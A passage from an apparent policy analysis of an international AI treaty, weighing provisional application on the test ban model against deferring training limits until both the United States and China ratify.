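Johnson proposed provisional application of the test ban treaty in 2003. Under her draft, every state that had ratified would take part unless it opted out, and states that had only signed could opt in by a decision of their governments. All the treaty's provisions except the entry condition would apply. She thought the legal obstacles were small, because the states had already set up a commission to build the monitoring network.

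Her best precedent was the 1990 treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had complicated its ratification. The parties agreed in July 1992 to apply parts of it provisionally, and it entered fully into force that November. But those governments wanted the treaty, and their difficulty was temporary. An AI treaty would probably be closer to the test ban, which some governments opposed while others waited for one another to ratify.

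Critics feared that provisional application would anger the United States, which might cut its funding or resume testing. They also thought it would signal a loss of hope in full entry into force and relieve the pressure on India, Pakistan and North Korea. Johnson replied that the pressure had already gone and that silence would not change American policy. She may have been right about the Bush administration, but the proposal never led to the protocol she wanted. According to the CTBTO, the test ban's supporters were still emphasising twenty years later that interim steps lacked the treaty's permanent legal force.

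In the five-player example, provisional application by China and the three blocs would give those four a joint gain of 77 units, which a firm American veto would otherwise deny them. It would also give the United States 28 units without joining. The option therefore protects the willing states against a permanent refusal but makes a refusal more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on the treaty. For instance, staying out would be worth much less if American companies had to follow the members' testing standards to sell in the members' markets.

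Provisional application would not let an American president avoid the Senate. The International Law Commission stresses that provisional application is not a way around domestic procedures, and states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally only as far as their constitutions allow. As with an executive agreement, a president acting alone could probably apply reporting duties but not limits on training runs.

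### Duties that begin when rivals join

Drafters could also separate the treaty's entry into force from its most demanding duties. The treaty would take effect after a small number of ratifications, and incident reporting, shared testing and preparations for inspection would begin then. Limits on training would apply only once both the United States and China had ratified. Other countries could ratify early without having to restrict their own developers while American and Chinese developers faced no limits.

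This change would remove the American veto over the institution but not over the training limits, and it would give China a veto over those limits too. Both countries would still have a reason to join, since neither could benefit from the other's restraint without accepting limits itself. The drawback is that nobody would have to limit training until both had ratified, and if one never did, the treaty would remain a system for exchanging information.

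Delay could do lasting damage even if the limits eventually apply. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues separately limits post-training, the further training of an existing model. They intend this limit for models built before the treaty took effect. Each month of delay would increase the number of these models and could make them more capable, so the situation would be more dangerous when the limits began. A treaty could reduce this problem by setting an earlier cut-off date, but it could enforce that date only against countries that later ratified.

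The trigger is easy to check if it names the countries that must ratify. A trigger based on compute, such as 90 percent of the world total, would adapt to new competitors but bring back the disputes over measurement. The text could combine the two by naming the United States and China and adding any state that later passes an agreed share of world compute. That would protect members against a new rival, but it would also let that rival suspend the limits by staying out.

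Deferred duties make early ratification less burdensome for a country like China, which would not have to limit its own training until the United States joined. But they do not give it a reason to ratify first, because ratifying first would reduce its leverage over the United States, as Beijing feared with the test ban.
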